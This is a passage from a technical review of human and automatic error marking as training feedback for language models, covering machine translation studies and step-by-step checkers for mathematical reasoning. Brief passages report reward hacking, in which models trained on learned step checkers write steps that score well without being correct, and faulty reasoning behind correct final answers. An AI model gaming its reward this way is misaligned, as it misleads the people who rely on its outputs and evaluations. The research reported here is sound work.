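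The calculation optimistically treats each verdict as independent. On another set of mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight language models that Iyengar examined as judges. Adding judges doesn't remove shared errors like these. A systematic completeness error is also worse than a random one, because a checker that always rejects the only good next step leaves the system stuck.

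### Why the labels must come from the system's own attempts

During training, the oracle judges proposals that come up as the checker makes its own decisions, including bad ones. Balcan and colleagues prove that behaviour cloning, a simpler method, can produce a much less sound checker from the same number of problems. In behaviour cloning, the labels are collected before training. A perfect judge filters the generator's proposals, and the checker learns to imitate the recorded verdicts.

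A perfect judge never rejects a good step, so the recordings don't contain anything the generator does after such a rejection. Suppose the generator correctly writes "+ 6" in line 3 of the algebra, and a learned checker rejects it. The generator might respond with a strange step it would never otherwise have written. The checker wasn't trained on that step and may accept it even if it is wrong, so a completeness error can lead to a soundness error.

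The proof constructs a generator that behaves this way. One bad step is hidden among so many good ones that it probably never appears in the recordings. After a wrong rejection, the generator proposes that step half the time. A checker trained on recordings can either reject most unfamiliar steps, which makes completeness errors common, or accept them and let the bad step through too.

The difference grows with the VC dimension d, a measure of how varied the candidate checkers are. With m training problems, and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, a behaviour-cloned checker that avoids frequent completeness errors makes a soundness error on about d/m of new problems. The interactive procedure reduces this to 1/m. If d is 100 and m is 10,000, these rates are 1% and 0.01%.

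This generator is artificial because it changes its behaviour only when a rejection was truly wrong, which a real model couldn't reliably detect. The theorem therefore shows that recordings can fail, but not how often they fail with real models. Still, a checker's feedback changes what the checker will have to judge next for any model that responds to rejection. This is a good reason to keep collecting marks on the current system's output rather than relying on an old set.

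The labels don't always have to come from a person watching the system. If each problem has only a few correct solutions and all of them are available, a program can label any proposal by checking whether it continues one of them. This still requires an expert to write the solutions beforehand.

### If the assumptions fail

The guarantees assume that one candidate checker is perfect. Balcan and colleagues (2025) show that without this assumption, the learner can still get within ε of the best candidate's error rate when solutions come from a fixed source. However, the number of marked solutions it needs grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. With a margin of one percentage point, the learned checker may misjudge 6% of solutions if the best candidate misjudges 5%. For a million candidates and this margin, their proof requires about 380,000 marked solutions instead of 1,840. *Verify to Amplify* leaves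 open whether a similar result holds for the combined system.

Its learning algorithms are also hard to run. Majority vote has to run every remaining candidate, which is impossible when the candidates are all the possible settings of a large neural network. Real checkers learn by ordinary training, which has no such limit on errors.

Another assumption is that a judge can tell whether a step is right from the problem and the earlier steps alone. This suits algebra, where line 3 either follows from line 2 or doesn't. Other errors may become visible only later. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example in which a model should favour ones when writing a string of zeros and ones. The checker ignores the last digit of each string it scores. Its score is the same whichever digit the model adds, so filtering step by step is no better than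 writing at random, even though the checker detects each bad digit one step later.

A system that can delete steps could still use this late information. Rohatgi and colleagues design one that repeatedly adds a step or removes the last one at random, guided by the checker's scores. They prove that, for a broad class of checker errors, its accuracy doesn't get worse as outputs get longer. The system in *Verify to Amplify* never undoes a step it has accepted, and *Verify to Amplify* lists limited backtracking as future work.

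The oracle must also be accurate. Majority vote permanently discards every candidate that disagrees with a label used for an update. If a false label contradicts the checker when the checker is right, the perfect candidate is discarded too. With thousands of problems to label, even a careful marker would probably make such a mistake. Balcan and colleagues leave noisy human feedback as an open problem, and how well the method would work in practice depends partly on how often real markers make mistakes.

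Finally, the oracle has to judge both whether a step is valid and whether it makes progress. Otherwise the generator could fill all ten steps with valid but useless operations, such as adding zero to both sides of an equation, and the checker would accept every one. Judging progress hardly matters for some tasks, such as keeping unsafe actions out of a plan.

In mathematics, a marker can find the error in the algebra example by substituting a number into each line, but a valid line that leads nowhere passes the same test. Recognising such a line is much harder because it usually takes some idea of how to solve the problem.

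## Experiments in which people mark or correct text

The theory so far covers the number of attempts and labels but not the time a person spends on each one, and its judges are mostly accurate. Experiments with human annotators can measure how long marking errors takes and how much a model improves from the marks. Most of these experiments concern machine translation, where an error can often be located in a particular word or phrase.

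### Marking and correcting the same translations

Kreutzer and colleagues ran the first study that measured both the effort people spend marking errors and what a model learns from the marks. The participants were ten native German speakers with advanced English, eight of them students of translation or interpreting and two of computational linguistics. They worked through German machine translations of English TED talks. Each highlighted the wrong words in 100 sentences, corrected another 100, and chose between the two methods for each of a further 100.

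Correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking it. The difference was 42 seconds per sentence in a statistical model that allowed for differences between annotators, talks and sentence lengths. Correcting also took 0.6 clicks and keystrokes per character, compared with 0.03 for marking. The paper's conclusion describes the saving as "several orders of magnitude", but the measured saving was less than one order of magnitude for time (fivefold) and slightly more than one for clicks and keystrokes (twentyfold).

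When annotators could choose between marking errors and correcting them, they chose marking for 61.9% of sentences. Marking was faster and so paid better per hour, but six of the ten annotators said afterwards that they generally preferred correcting. Many annotators marked when single words were wrong and corrected when words were missing or out of order.

The same people also judged translations more harshly when correcting. They left 26% of sentences without a mark but only 0.3% without an edit, and they changed more than twice as many words as they marked. Some of the edits were unnecessary. The model had translated "It was a thick forest" as "Es war ein dicker Wald". One annotator rightly replaced "dicker", which suggests a fat forest, with a form of "dicht" (dense), but also replaced "Es war", a good translation of "It was", with the wordier "Es handelte sich um".

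### How the model learned from the marks

The learner was a translation model already trained on 5.9 million general sentence pairs. Kreutzer and colleagues fine-tuned one copy on 1,035 corrected sentences and another on 1,042 marked ones. With marks, training adjusts the model's parameters θ to maximise this sum over all the marked translations:

L(θ) = Σ δₜ log p(ŷₜ | x, ŷ₁ … ŷₜ₋₁)

x is the English sentence, ŷₜ is the token the model wrote at position t, and p is the probability the model gave that token, given the tokens before it. The weight δₜ is +0.5 if the annotator left the token unmarked and −0.5 if the annotator marked it.

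If someone marks "dicker" in the forest sentence, training makes "Es", "war", "ein" and "Wald" more probable in their positions and "dicker" less probable after "Es war ein". As in the algebra example, the penalty doesn't indicate the right word, "dichter", which a correction would directly make more probable.

Kreutzer and colleagues compared the results with human reference translations of 1,043 other sentences. BLEU measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with the reference, on a scale from 0 to 100. TER measures how much editing is needed to turn the translation into the reference, so lower is better. METEOR resembles BLEU but also counts related words as matches.

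| What the model learned from | BLEU | TER | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 23.9 | 58.6 | 42.7 |
| All corrections | 24.6 | 57.4 | 44.7 |
| One fifth of the corrections | 24.1 | 57.9 | 44.2 |
| Marks, with a penalty on marked words | 24.6 | 57.4 | 44.2 |
| Marks, ignoring marked words | 24.4 | 57.5 | 44.0 |
| Random marks | 24.1 | 58.1 | 43.5 |
| Corrections reduced to one score per sentence | 24.6 | 57.4 | 44.7 |
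| Marks reduced to one score per sentence | 24.5 | 57.6 | 43.8 |

Training on marks and training on corrections gave the same BLEU and TER, but corrections gave better METEOR scores. Making one fifth of the corrections took about as much effort as making all the marks. With effort matched in this way, marks raised BLEU by 0.7 points and corrections by 0.2, while METEOR was the same for both. Kreutzer and colleagues also trained on subsets of different sizes. They concluded that marks were the better use of annotators' time beyond about five and a half hours of work, although the results from marks varied more.

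Three bilingual raters compared 120 translations from each fine-tuned model with the original model's versions. They judged 64% of translations from the model trained on marks, and 65.2% from the model trained on corrections, to be at least as good as the original. They judged the rest, about a third for each model, to be worse. The gap was larger for clear improvements, at 43.0% for marks and 49.1% for corrections, but six points is weak evidence with only 120 translations from each model.

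### How much of the gain came from the location

The last row of the table matters most for location-only feedback. Kreutzer and colleagues replaced the separate word weights with a single weight for the whole sentence, based on the share of words marked. This removed the information about which words were wrong, yet BLEU reached 24.5. So 0.6 of the 0.7 BLEU points gained did not depend on location, and neither did about five sixths of the gain on TER and three quarters of the gain on METEOR.

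The printed formula for this run sets the weight to the number of marked words divided by sentence length, which would give the worst translations the most weight. Kreutzer and colleagues presumably used the share of unmarked words instead. Reducing the corrections to sentence scores also did not worsen results on any of the three measures, so this experiment may have been too small to detect what more detailed feedback adds.

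The experiment shows that the model made little use of the errors' locations, but locating the errors may still have helped the annotators. The sentence score counts the words they highlighted, so they had to look for each error. A person who gives an overall rating without that search might produce a less accurate score.

The random marks are of limited use as a control because they differed from the human marks in number as well as in place. Each word had a one-in-two chance of being marked, whereas people left a quarter of the sentences unmarked and probably marked far fewer than half of all words. If this run also used weights of +0.5 and −0.5, its rewards and penalties would have roughly cancelled out.

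A better control would have been to fine-tune the model on its own TED translations without any feedback. This method, called self-training, can help a model adapt to a new kind of text. Kreutzer and colleagues report no such run, so part of the improvement could have come from training on TED talks rather than from the feedback.

### Simulated marks on a larger scale

An earlier experiment did include self-training. Petrushkov, Khadivi and Matusov (2018), in *Learning from Chunk-based Feedback in Neural Machine Translation*, proposed that users highlight the correct parts of a translation. No such data existed, so they simulated it. For each machine translation, a program found the longest run of words it shared with a human reference and marked that run as correct. Training raised the probability of the words in the run and ignored the rest.

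They tested two models that had to adapt to unfamiliar text, one translating German news into English and the other translating English e-commerce text into Spanish. These are the BLEU scores:

| Training on the new text | German to English | English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.6 | 32.7 |
| The model's own translations, no feedback | 31.4 | 35.6 |
| The same, with the best sentence-level feedback | 31.6 | 36.2 |
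| The same, with marks on correct passages | 32.3 | 38.8 |
| Human reference translations | 34.3 | 42.6 |

Self-training alone improved the first model by 0.8 points and the second by 2.9. The 0.8-point gain is slightly larger than the total gain from human marks in the study by Kreutzer and colleagues, though the models and amounts of text were very different.

Location mattered much more here. Sentence-level feedback added at most 0.6 points to self-training, while marks added 0.9 and 3.2 points, or between 30% and 45% of what reference translations added. One likely reason for the difference from the human study is that these models learned from far more sentences, 800,000 and 1.5 million rather than about a thousand. A single marked word has little effect, but a word that recurs in many sentences can be marked consistently.

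In one example from the German data, the model translated "Die Krise ist vorüber" ("The crisis is over") as "The crisis is above all" after self-training, but translated it correctly after training with marks. In the training data, "vorüber" should have been translated as "over" nine times. The original model had done so three times, and the marks reinforced those correct translations.

The simulation makes marks look more useful than they would be in practice, because the program had access to the reference and its marks therefore carried information about a professional translator's wording. The simulated marks were also too strict. Kreutzer and colleagues point out that they reject "Hazara-Bevölkerung" in one sentence, although it is a valid translation of "Hazara population".

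Petrushkov and colleagues then added mistakes to the marks. Leaving a quarter of the correct words unmarked made hardly any difference. Marking wrong words as correct did more damage. The Spanish score fell from 38.8 to 38.1 when 10% of the marked words were wrong, to 37.2 at 25%, and to 35.6 at 50%, the same as with no feedback. These errors were random, however, whereas a real marker might make systematic ones.

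### Learning from professional translators' marks

Every year, professional translators mark errors in the output of systems entered in the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) competition. Until recently, developers used these marks mainly to evaluate systems or to train automatic metrics. Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, used them to train a translation model directly, with a method they call Training with Annotations. They had about 28,000 marked translations from English to German and 31,000 from Chinese to English.

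The method treats three parts of each translation differently:

- Before the first error, training raises the probability of each word, as if the text were a good example.
- In each marked span, training lowers the probability of the span as a whole.
- After the first error, training ignores all unmarked text.

The penalty on a marked span is −|w| log(1 − p), where p is the model's probability of writing the whole span. The weight w is 5 for a major error, 1 for most minor errors and 0.1 for minor punctuation errors. The method therefore uses each error's severity and location, but not its category.

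Penalising the whole span lets training determine which part of it to make less likely. Suppose the correct phrase is "a blessing in adversity", and the model wrote "a blessing in disguise", with "disguise" split into two tokens, "dis" and "guise". If the model gives "dis" a probability of 0.4 and "guise" a probability of 0.99 after "dis", the span "disguise" has a probability of about 0.4. Training can reduce this to about 0.02 by making "dis" improbable, without the model having to unlearn the useful fact about English that "guise" follows "dis".

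Zhang and colleagues added the parts of the method one at a time and measured the results with MetricX, an automatic measure of translation errors on which lower is better:

| Training on the marked translations | English to German | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.20 | 4.94 |
| Copy everything, errors included | 3.57 | 4.25 |
| Skip the marked words | 3.49 | 4.12 |
| Also penalise the marked spans | 3.33 | 4.09 |
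| Also ignore everything after the first error | 2.94 | 4.09 |

Copying everything helped because the competition systems were better on average than the learner, a fairly small model with 602 million parameters. In that respect, the translations acted as demonstrations. Using the marks produced a further gain of 0.63 for German and 0.16 for English.

For German, most of that further gain came from ignoring everything after the first error. An unmarked word late in a sentence may be right only as a continuation of an earlier mistake, and a good model should rarely have to continue from such a mistake. This step only requires an annotator to mark where the first error starts, without giving its severity or type. For translation into English, however, it made no difference to MetricX scores, and Zhang and colleagues don't know why.

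The form of the penalty also mattered a great deal, and a poor choice can make useful marks look worthless. Zhang and colleagues tried minimising log p for each marked span, which is close to what Kreutzer and colleagues did for single words. The German score was then 3.48 instead of 2.94. For translation into English it was 4.73, which is worse than copying everything and ignoring the marks. This is probably because the pressure from log p stays strong even when the model has almost stopped writing the marked words, whereas the pressure from log(1 − p) fades as p approaches zero.

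Sentence-level methods did worse on German when they had only the competition systems' translations to learn from. Zhang and colleagues turned the same annotations into preference pairs, in which the translation with less serious errors was the winner. They trained on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the winner relative to the loser. DPO scored 3.79, worse than copying everything. For Chinese to English, it did about as well as the marks on MetricX but much worse on COMET, another automatic measure.

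But once the training data included human reference translations, simply training on the references and the translations in which annotators had found no error came close to Training with Annotations. This filter scored 2.95 for German and 4.00 for English, compared with 2.88 and 3.97 for Training with Annotations. It requires annotators to judge only whether each translation contains an error. Zhang and colleagues did not test it without the references, so it is unclear how well it would work when nobody can supply good translations.

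All these scores are automatic, and MetricX was trained on the same competition annotations. In German, the new method also did better on COMET, which was not trained on them.

### Marks as rewards

Training directly on marked text uses each mark once, whereas a reward model trained to predict marks can score any number of new outputs.

Wu and colleagues had workers mark errors in long answers to factual questions, then trained three reward models on this feedback. One scored passages for irrelevance and repetition, another scored statements for accuracy, and the third scored the whole answer for completeness. For comparison, the same workers also chose the better answer from pairs. Each kind of feedback took about six minutes per question, whereas writing an answer takes about 15.

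The model trained on detailed feedback made fewer factual errors than the model trained on preferences. Human judges preferred its answers overall in 30.5% of cases, preferred the other model's in 24.5%, and saw no difference in 45%. The gain was modest, but the other model had been trained on the same kind of judgement that the test measured. Wu and colleagues also found that their preference reward model picked the better answer only 57.2% of the time, not much better than chance. Long answers often have different faults, so it can be hard to say which is better overall.

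In *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings*, Ramos, Almeida and colleagues (2024) used xCOMET, an existing evaluation model, to predict the spans and severity of translation errors. They compared giving a reward for each token with giving a single reward for each sentence, using models of up to about nine billion parameters. Token rewards led to more stable training and better translations in both automatic and human evaluations. They used predicted spans instead of human marks partly because human marks are expensive, and partly because a mark alone doesn't show how serious an error is.

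Google's translation team has since used span rewards in models of 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward system with five parts. One part, trained on professional translators' annotations from 2020 to 2023, predicts error spans, and another marks passages that don't sound as if a native speaker wrote them. The system adds these local rewards to scores for the whole translation.

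Professional translators compared the 27-billion-parameter model with Gemma 3, the model it started from, in ten language pairs. The new model was clearly better in seven pairs and about equal in the two into German. It was worse from Japanese to English, where it mistranslated more names. The team also trained the model on a large set of synthetic translations and didn't test it without the span rewards, so the spans' contribution to these results is unknown.

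More detailed rewards can produce worse results. *Text2Grad* (2025) turns written critiques of summaries into rewards on spans of text. Giving every token its own reward led to substantially worse summaries than giving each span one reward, and took six to eight times as many annotation tokens. With a reward for every token, the language model that annotates the summaries has to judge words that are neither good nor bad on their own, which adds noise.

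### Written feedback and revised text

Instead of rewarding or penalising the original words, a model can use feedback to write a better version and then learn from that version. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, call their form of this method imitation learning from language feedback. It has four steps:

1. A model summarises a post from the website Reddit.
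2. A person describes the summary's most important shortcoming in their own words.
3. A model writes five revisions based on that comment, then picks the one that seems to follow the comment best.
4. Fine-tuning teaches a model to write the chosen revision directly.

After training on 5,000 such revisions, the model's summaries beat human-written ones in 31.3% of comparisons. Fine-tuning on human-written summaries gave 28.9%, and on the unrevised summaries 27.3%. Each of these figures has an uncertainty of 1.7 points, so the revisions were at least about as useful as the human-written summaries. The best result, 50.8%, came from combining the revisions with a reward model trained on preferences.

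Scheurer and colleagues also asked a model to improve its summaries without feedback, an important control for later work on marks. People preferred these blind revisions to the originals 59.4% of the time, compared with 63.9% for revisions based on a comment, so most of the improvement came from trying again. But the comments did direct the changes. Revisions based on a comment fixed the most important shortcoming 49.6% of the time, while blind revisions did so 30.8% of the time.

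Written descriptions of errors may add little when people also supply corrections. In *Improving Multi-Hop Reasoning in LLMs by Learning from Rich Human Feedback*, Joshi, Kalyanaraman and colleagues (2024) collected a correction, an error type and a written description of the error, including which step was wrong, for about 2,200 model answers. Leaving the descriptions out of training lowered accuracy from 61.6% to 61.1% on one set of questions and raised it from 75.5% to 79.5% on another. The corrections probably provided most of the benefit. Because this test always included them, it can't show how much descriptions help on their own.

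### Highlighting what readers dislike

CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) combined marks with revisions in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*. Four annotators read answers by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to demanding questions about restaurant reviews, news stories, Wikipedia pages and research papers. They highlighted passages they liked or disliked and ticked reasons from a list, such as "It's too wordy" or "It lacks depth or useful detail". On average, they highlighted 4.7 passages they disliked and 0.5 they liked per answer.

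The same Llama model then rewrote the answer, fixing one disliked passage at a time from beginning to end. Each step produced a preference pair, with the new version as the winner and the previous one as the loser. This yielded 1,303 pairs from 277 annotated answers. The two versions in a pair differ in only about one place, which makes it much clearer what made the winner better. When two answers are written independently, the winner is usually better in some respects and worse in others.

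Annotating two answers and choosing the better one took 455 seconds on average. Choosing alone took 419 seconds, so the detailed feedback seems to have added only 36 seconds. On average, annotators highlighted about ten passages and ticked about 40 reasons for each pair of answers, which they could hardly have done in 36 seconds. Perhaps the highlighting replaced thinking they would otherwise have done while choosing, or made the final choice quicker.

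CH-Wang and colleagues used Elo scores, a rating system from chess, to compare the resulting models. A model's chance of beating another depends on the gap between their scores. The human ratings come from 263 comparisons of answers to 40 questions. The last column shows the 95% interval for each model's score relative to the best one.

| What the model learned from | Elo from human judges | Difference from the best model |
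|---|---|---|
| No further training | 1383 | −305 to −71 |
| Fully revised answers, as examples to copy | 1377 | −310 to −70 |
| Choices between two independent answers | 1465 | −247 to −4 |
| Pairs from the first revision only | 1525 | −183 to +52 |
| Pairs of original and fully revised answers | 1612 | −155 to +52 |
| Pairs from every step, cut to 277 | 1620 | −120 to +105 |
| Pairs from every step | 1634 | best |

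The best model's lead of 169 points over the one trained on ordinary choices means it should win about 73% of the time, but the interval is very wide, from 51% to 81%. An automatic judge made 2,898 comparisons and found a larger gap of 253 points, with an interval from 207 to 291. The advantage over training on ordinary choices is therefore probably real. The human judgements don't separate the four kinds of training on revisions from one another.

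This experiment still does not test location alone, because the model saw why the annotators disliked each passage as well as where it was, and a reason such as "It's too wordy" comes close to an instruction. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest dropping the reasons in future work, so that the model would have to guess what was wrong, but they did not test this or blind revision. In the experiment by Scheurer and colleagues, blind revision produced most of the improvement in the summaries, so some of the Elo gain here might have occurred without any marks.

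The training method mattered here too. When CH-Wang and colleagues used DPO on the step-by-step pairs, the model sometimes broke down completely, so they had to use a variant designed for pairs of very similar texts.

### Who placed the marks

Few of the markers in these experiments, if any, were non-experts:

| Study | Who placed the marks | What else they supplied | Model trained |
|---|---|---|---|
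| Kreutzer and colleagues | Ten students, mostly of translation | Corrections of other sentences | Small recurrent network |
| Petrushkov and colleagues | A program with access to a human translation | Nothing | Small recurrent network |
| Zhang and colleagues | Professional translators | Error types and severity | 602 million parameters |
| Wu and colleagues | Paid workers with source passages | Error types and a corrected answer | T5-large, an older language model |
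| CH-Wang and colleagues | Four annotators with source documents | Reasons for each mark | 8 billion parameters |

CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators may not have been able to write better answers, but they marked what they disliked as readers. Marking dislikes is easier than finding a mistake in a proof, and readers can reasonably disagree about what they dislike.

Petrushkov and colleagues hoped that non-experts who know only the language of the translation could highlight its good parts, with help from a picture or from what they already know about the subject. An example from the study by Kreutzer and colleagues suggests that this could work for some errors. The model translated "killed" in "He killed 63 percent of the Hazara population" as "starb", which means "died". A German reader would see that "He died 63 percent" is wrong, even without knowing English.

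In the other, the model changed the software name "cadnano" to "Caboano". The German sentence still reads well, so someone who can't read the English has no reason to suspect an error. Even the bilingual annotators left this error in their correction. Non-experts may therefore be much better at marking errors that make a text sound wrong than errors that only make it untrue. A model trained on their marks could become more fluent without becoming more accurate.

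Another limit is that most of the models were small, and it isn't obvious which way this biases the results. A stronger model is more likely to have the right word among its alternatives, so marking an error might help it almost as much as correcting it, but its remaining errors may be harder for people to find. Scheurer and colleagues found that the ability to use feedback can depend heavily on size. When they told models exactly which offensive words to remove from a sentence, a model with 175 billion parameters produced the right sentence 38.5% of the time, and one with 6.7 billion only 8.2%.

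## Step-by-step labels in training models to reason

In the translation study by Kreutzer and colleagues, most of the benefit of marking did not depend on where the errors were. Location should matter more in mathematical reasoning, because one wrong step can invalidate all the steps after it. Researchers have compared step-by-step feedback with final-answer feedback more directly in mathematics than in translation.

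### The first two comparisons

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind trained a model with 70 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. They tested 91 people as annotators and kept the 21 who found the first major mistake in at least three of four trial solutions. A major mistake was a step that contained a false statement or that the solver would have to undo to reach the right solution. After removing the work of four annotators who often disagreed with the others, they had annotations for 1,560 solutions.

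From these annotations the researchers derived 9,856 step labels, in the way described earlier, and trained a checker on them.

A second checker learned only from final answers. If a solution reached the wrong answer, every step in it was labelled "incorrect", including the correct ones. These labels need no annotators, so the checker could learn from 96 solutions to each of about 7,000 problems.

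Both checkers then helped to choose among 96 solutions to each test problem. A majority vote picks the most common final answer, while a weighted vote adds up the checker's estimates of how likely each solution is to be correct and picks the answer with the highest total. Suppose three solutions to the earlier equation end in x = 10, with scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, and one ends in x = 4 with a score of 0.9. A majority vote gives 10, but the weighted vote gives 4 because 0.9 is more than the other three scores combined, which total 0.5.

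Human annotators also looked for wrong steps in solutions whose final answers were correct:

| How the model learned, and how the system chose a solution | Wrong final answers | Faulty reasoning among correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Copying human solutions, majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Copying, checker trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Copying, checker trained on marks | 14.1% | 3.5% |
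| Reinforcement learning on final answers, majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers, checker trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Copying, then reinforcement learning with the final-answer checker | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Copying, then reinforcement learning with the marks checker | 12.9% | 3.8% |

When the checkers only chose among solutions, the one trained on marks did better by less than a point on both measures. The figures for faulty reasoning are very uncertain. The 3.5% would be 0.5% if both raters had to agree that a step was wrong, and 6.5% if one was enough. The checker trained on marks started from the parameters of the final-answer checker, so the experiment measured what marks add to outcome feedback, not how well they work alone.

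Rewarding only the final answer left more bad reasoning in the solutions. One solution correctly calculated that someone uses 12 face masks in two days, but its reasoning included the line that he "goes out 6 face masks every day".

Surprisingly, the final-answer checker had partly learned to locate errors. Its judgements of individual steps agreed with the human labels 85% of the time, but only 77% of the time with the final-answer labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for the checker than working out the answer. They warn that training on final answers may not have this effect in fields where bad steps often lead to good results.

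Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI ran a larger comparison in 2023 on MATH, a collection of harder competition problems. Their labellers rated each step as positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first mistake. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 step labels on about 75,000 solutions. To get more from each label, the researchers favoured solutions that the current checker rated highly despite a wrong final answer, because these must contain a mistake that the checker had missed.

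Lightman and colleagues trained a checker on step-by-step labels. It estimated the probability that each step was correct and multiplied the estimates to score the whole solution. Six steps at 0.95 each give a score of 0.74, but lowering one of them to 0.1 reduces the score to 0.08. A model wrote 1,860 solutions to each test problem. Choosing the highest-scoring solution gave the correct answer to 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% using a checker trained on final answers and 69.6% using a majority vote. The researchers graded only the final answers, so these figures don't show whether the reasoning improved.

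The two checkers had learned from different sets of solutions, so the gap of almost six points between them is hard to interpret. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller, fairer comparison, using the finished checker instead of human labellers. Some new checkers learned from its step labels, and others only from its verdict on whether a solution contained any mistake. The step labels worked better at every amount of training data. The two kinds of label differed only in whether they located the first mistake, so this is good evidence that location helps a checker learn, although the labels came from a model rather than people.

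The harder problems may explain why step labels helped more here than on GSM8K. The ProcessBench annotations showed that a solution with a correct answer is much more likely to contain a wrong step when the problem is hard, so the final answer is weaker evidence that the steps are right. Lightman and colleagues also had nearly 50 times as many labelled solutions.

### Why final answers took over

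To train reasoning models, developers turned to reinforcement learning on final answers that a program can check, often called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Human step labels did not become the standard method.

Cost was one reason for replacing expert step labels with automatic ones. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) describes expert labelling as difficult to scale and produces its step labels automatically. The automatic label for a step is usually the success rate of completions sampled from that step.

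These automatic labels are cheaper but not necessarily better. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) lists the ProcessBench scores of two checkers built on the same seven-billion-parameter mathematics model. The one trained on PRM800K scored 56.5, and the one trained on labels from sampled completions scored 28.9. The training sets differed in other ways too, but automatic labeling can mark a wrong step as good when the model recovers from it and still reaches the right answer.

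A model trained with rewards from a learned step checker can also learn to write steps that score well without being correct. For this reason, *VeriGate* (2026) warns against using such a checker as the main reward. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that checking final answers by program had removed this weakness, and that learned step checkers bring it back.

DeepSeek gave similar reasons in its January 2025 report on R1, an influential reasoning model. The company had found that steps in general reasoning were hard to define and hard to check, and that using a learned checker led to reward hacking.

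Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) add in *InT* that even an accurate checker doesn't supply a replacement for a bad step. They chose not to train a checker for their own experiments because of the resources required, noting that one well-known series of checkers had needed about three million sampled solutions.

However, a model trained on final answers learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts fail. On the olympiad-level problems that Yang and colleagues collected, more than 80% of the groups of attempts failed entirely at the start of training. Many of the failed attempts began well, and over 60% of the first errors came after the 50th step. This has led several research groups to add the locations of errors back into training, usually with a model marking them.

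### Restarting from the faulty step

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, have the model find its own mistake and try again from there. For each training problem, their method works as follows:

1. The model attempts the problem until an attempt fails. It also makes four ordinary attempts.
2. The model rereads the failed attempt, which it wrote as a numbered series of thoughts, and names the first wrong one.
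3. It writes four new continuations from just before that thought.
4. A program checks the final answers. Training compares the four continuations only with one another and leaves the opening they share unchanged.

The process uses no reference solution or correction, but it needs a program that can check whether an answer is right. The mark only determines where the model tries again, and the model learns from the new continuations.

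Their theory shows why a good restart point could help. Suppose the model could do clearly better at only one in ten of the points it passes through. Compared with random restarts, a perfect way of finding those points lets the method make an update with one-hundredth as many samples, and makes the guaranteed improvement five times as large.

The main baseline was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the standard method described earlier, with the same total of eight attempts per problem. Another baseline restarted from a random thought. Samanta and colleagues trained two models on 400 olympiad problems and tested them on ten sets of questions. Restarting at the self-located error gave the best result on seven sets for Qwen2.5-14B and six for OLMo-3-7B. These are some of the accuracies in percent, averaged over three training runs for each method:

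| Model and test | Untrained | GRPO | Random restart | Restart at self-located error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, olympiad mathematics | 26.0 | 25.0 | 25.7 | 25.5 |
| Qwen, materials science | 30.0 | 29.4 | 37.5 | 39.3 |
| Qwen, physics | 26.6 | 26.9 | 39.8 | 45.5 |
| OLMo, materials science | 44.6 | 51.3 | 37.9 | 55.9 |
| OLMo, physics | 45.4 | 42.3 | 33.9 | 54.5 |

The value of location is less clear than the number of wins suggests. None of the methods improved Qwen on olympiad problems, the kind it had trained on. On materials science and physics, random restarts gave Qwen most of the gain over GRPO, so much of the benefit there may have come from restarting itself rather than from where it restarted. For OLMo, random restarts did worse than GRPO and located ones did better, as one would expect if location matters. But the results varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation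 of 18.9 points for random restarts on OLMo's materials science test.

Support is clearer in a coding experiment, where OLMo reached the same pass rates two to three times faster with self-located restarts than with GRPO or random restarts. The model was tested on the same problems it trained on, but its programs had to pass held-out unit tests.

Samanta and colleagues compared the restart points in this experiment with the errors that a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, found in the same attempts. About half of the restarts came at or before the error, sometimes discarding correct work. The rest came after it, so the model kept building on the mistake. At least one of the four continuations succeeded after 28.7% of the early or exact restarts and 16.3% of the late ones. The placement of the restarts probably explains part of this difference, though some attempts may have been easier to rescue.

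### Replacing the faulty step

InT, short for intervention training, gives the model much more help. Its purpose is to make progress on problems that a four-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, almost never solves:

1. The model attempts a problem and fails.
2. The same model compares its attempt with a reference solution, finds the first wrong step and writes a single step to replace it.
3. The model writes 32 continuations from the new step. The researchers keep the new step only if at least one continuation reaches the right answer.
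4. Fine-tuning teaches the model to write the correct opening followed by the new step, without the rest of the solution.
5. Ordinary reinforcement learning on final answers follows.

The model writes the correction itself, but a person or a stronger model has already solved most of the problems. The researchers target the first error because a failed attempt can't become correct until someone fixes that error, and fixing it often removes the later ones.

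Before any training, Yang and colleagues tested how much each part of this help was worth. They took 334 problems that the model had failed in all of 128 attempts and gave it 32 new tries at each:

| Where the new tries started | Problems solved at least once | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| From the beginning | 40 | 0.10% |
| Just before the first error | 31 | 0.07% |
| Just after the first error | 29 | 0.07% |
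| After a correction written without the reference solution | 47 | 0.17% |
| After a correction written with the reference solution | 80 | 1.56% |
| After a larger model's correction, written with the reference solution | 101 | 2.87% |

Retrying from the wrong step was no better than starting again, and hardly better than continuing after the mistake. Supplying a correction made success about 20 times more likely. This fits the earlier calculation, in which marking an error helps far less than correcting it when the model is unlikely to write the right step itself.

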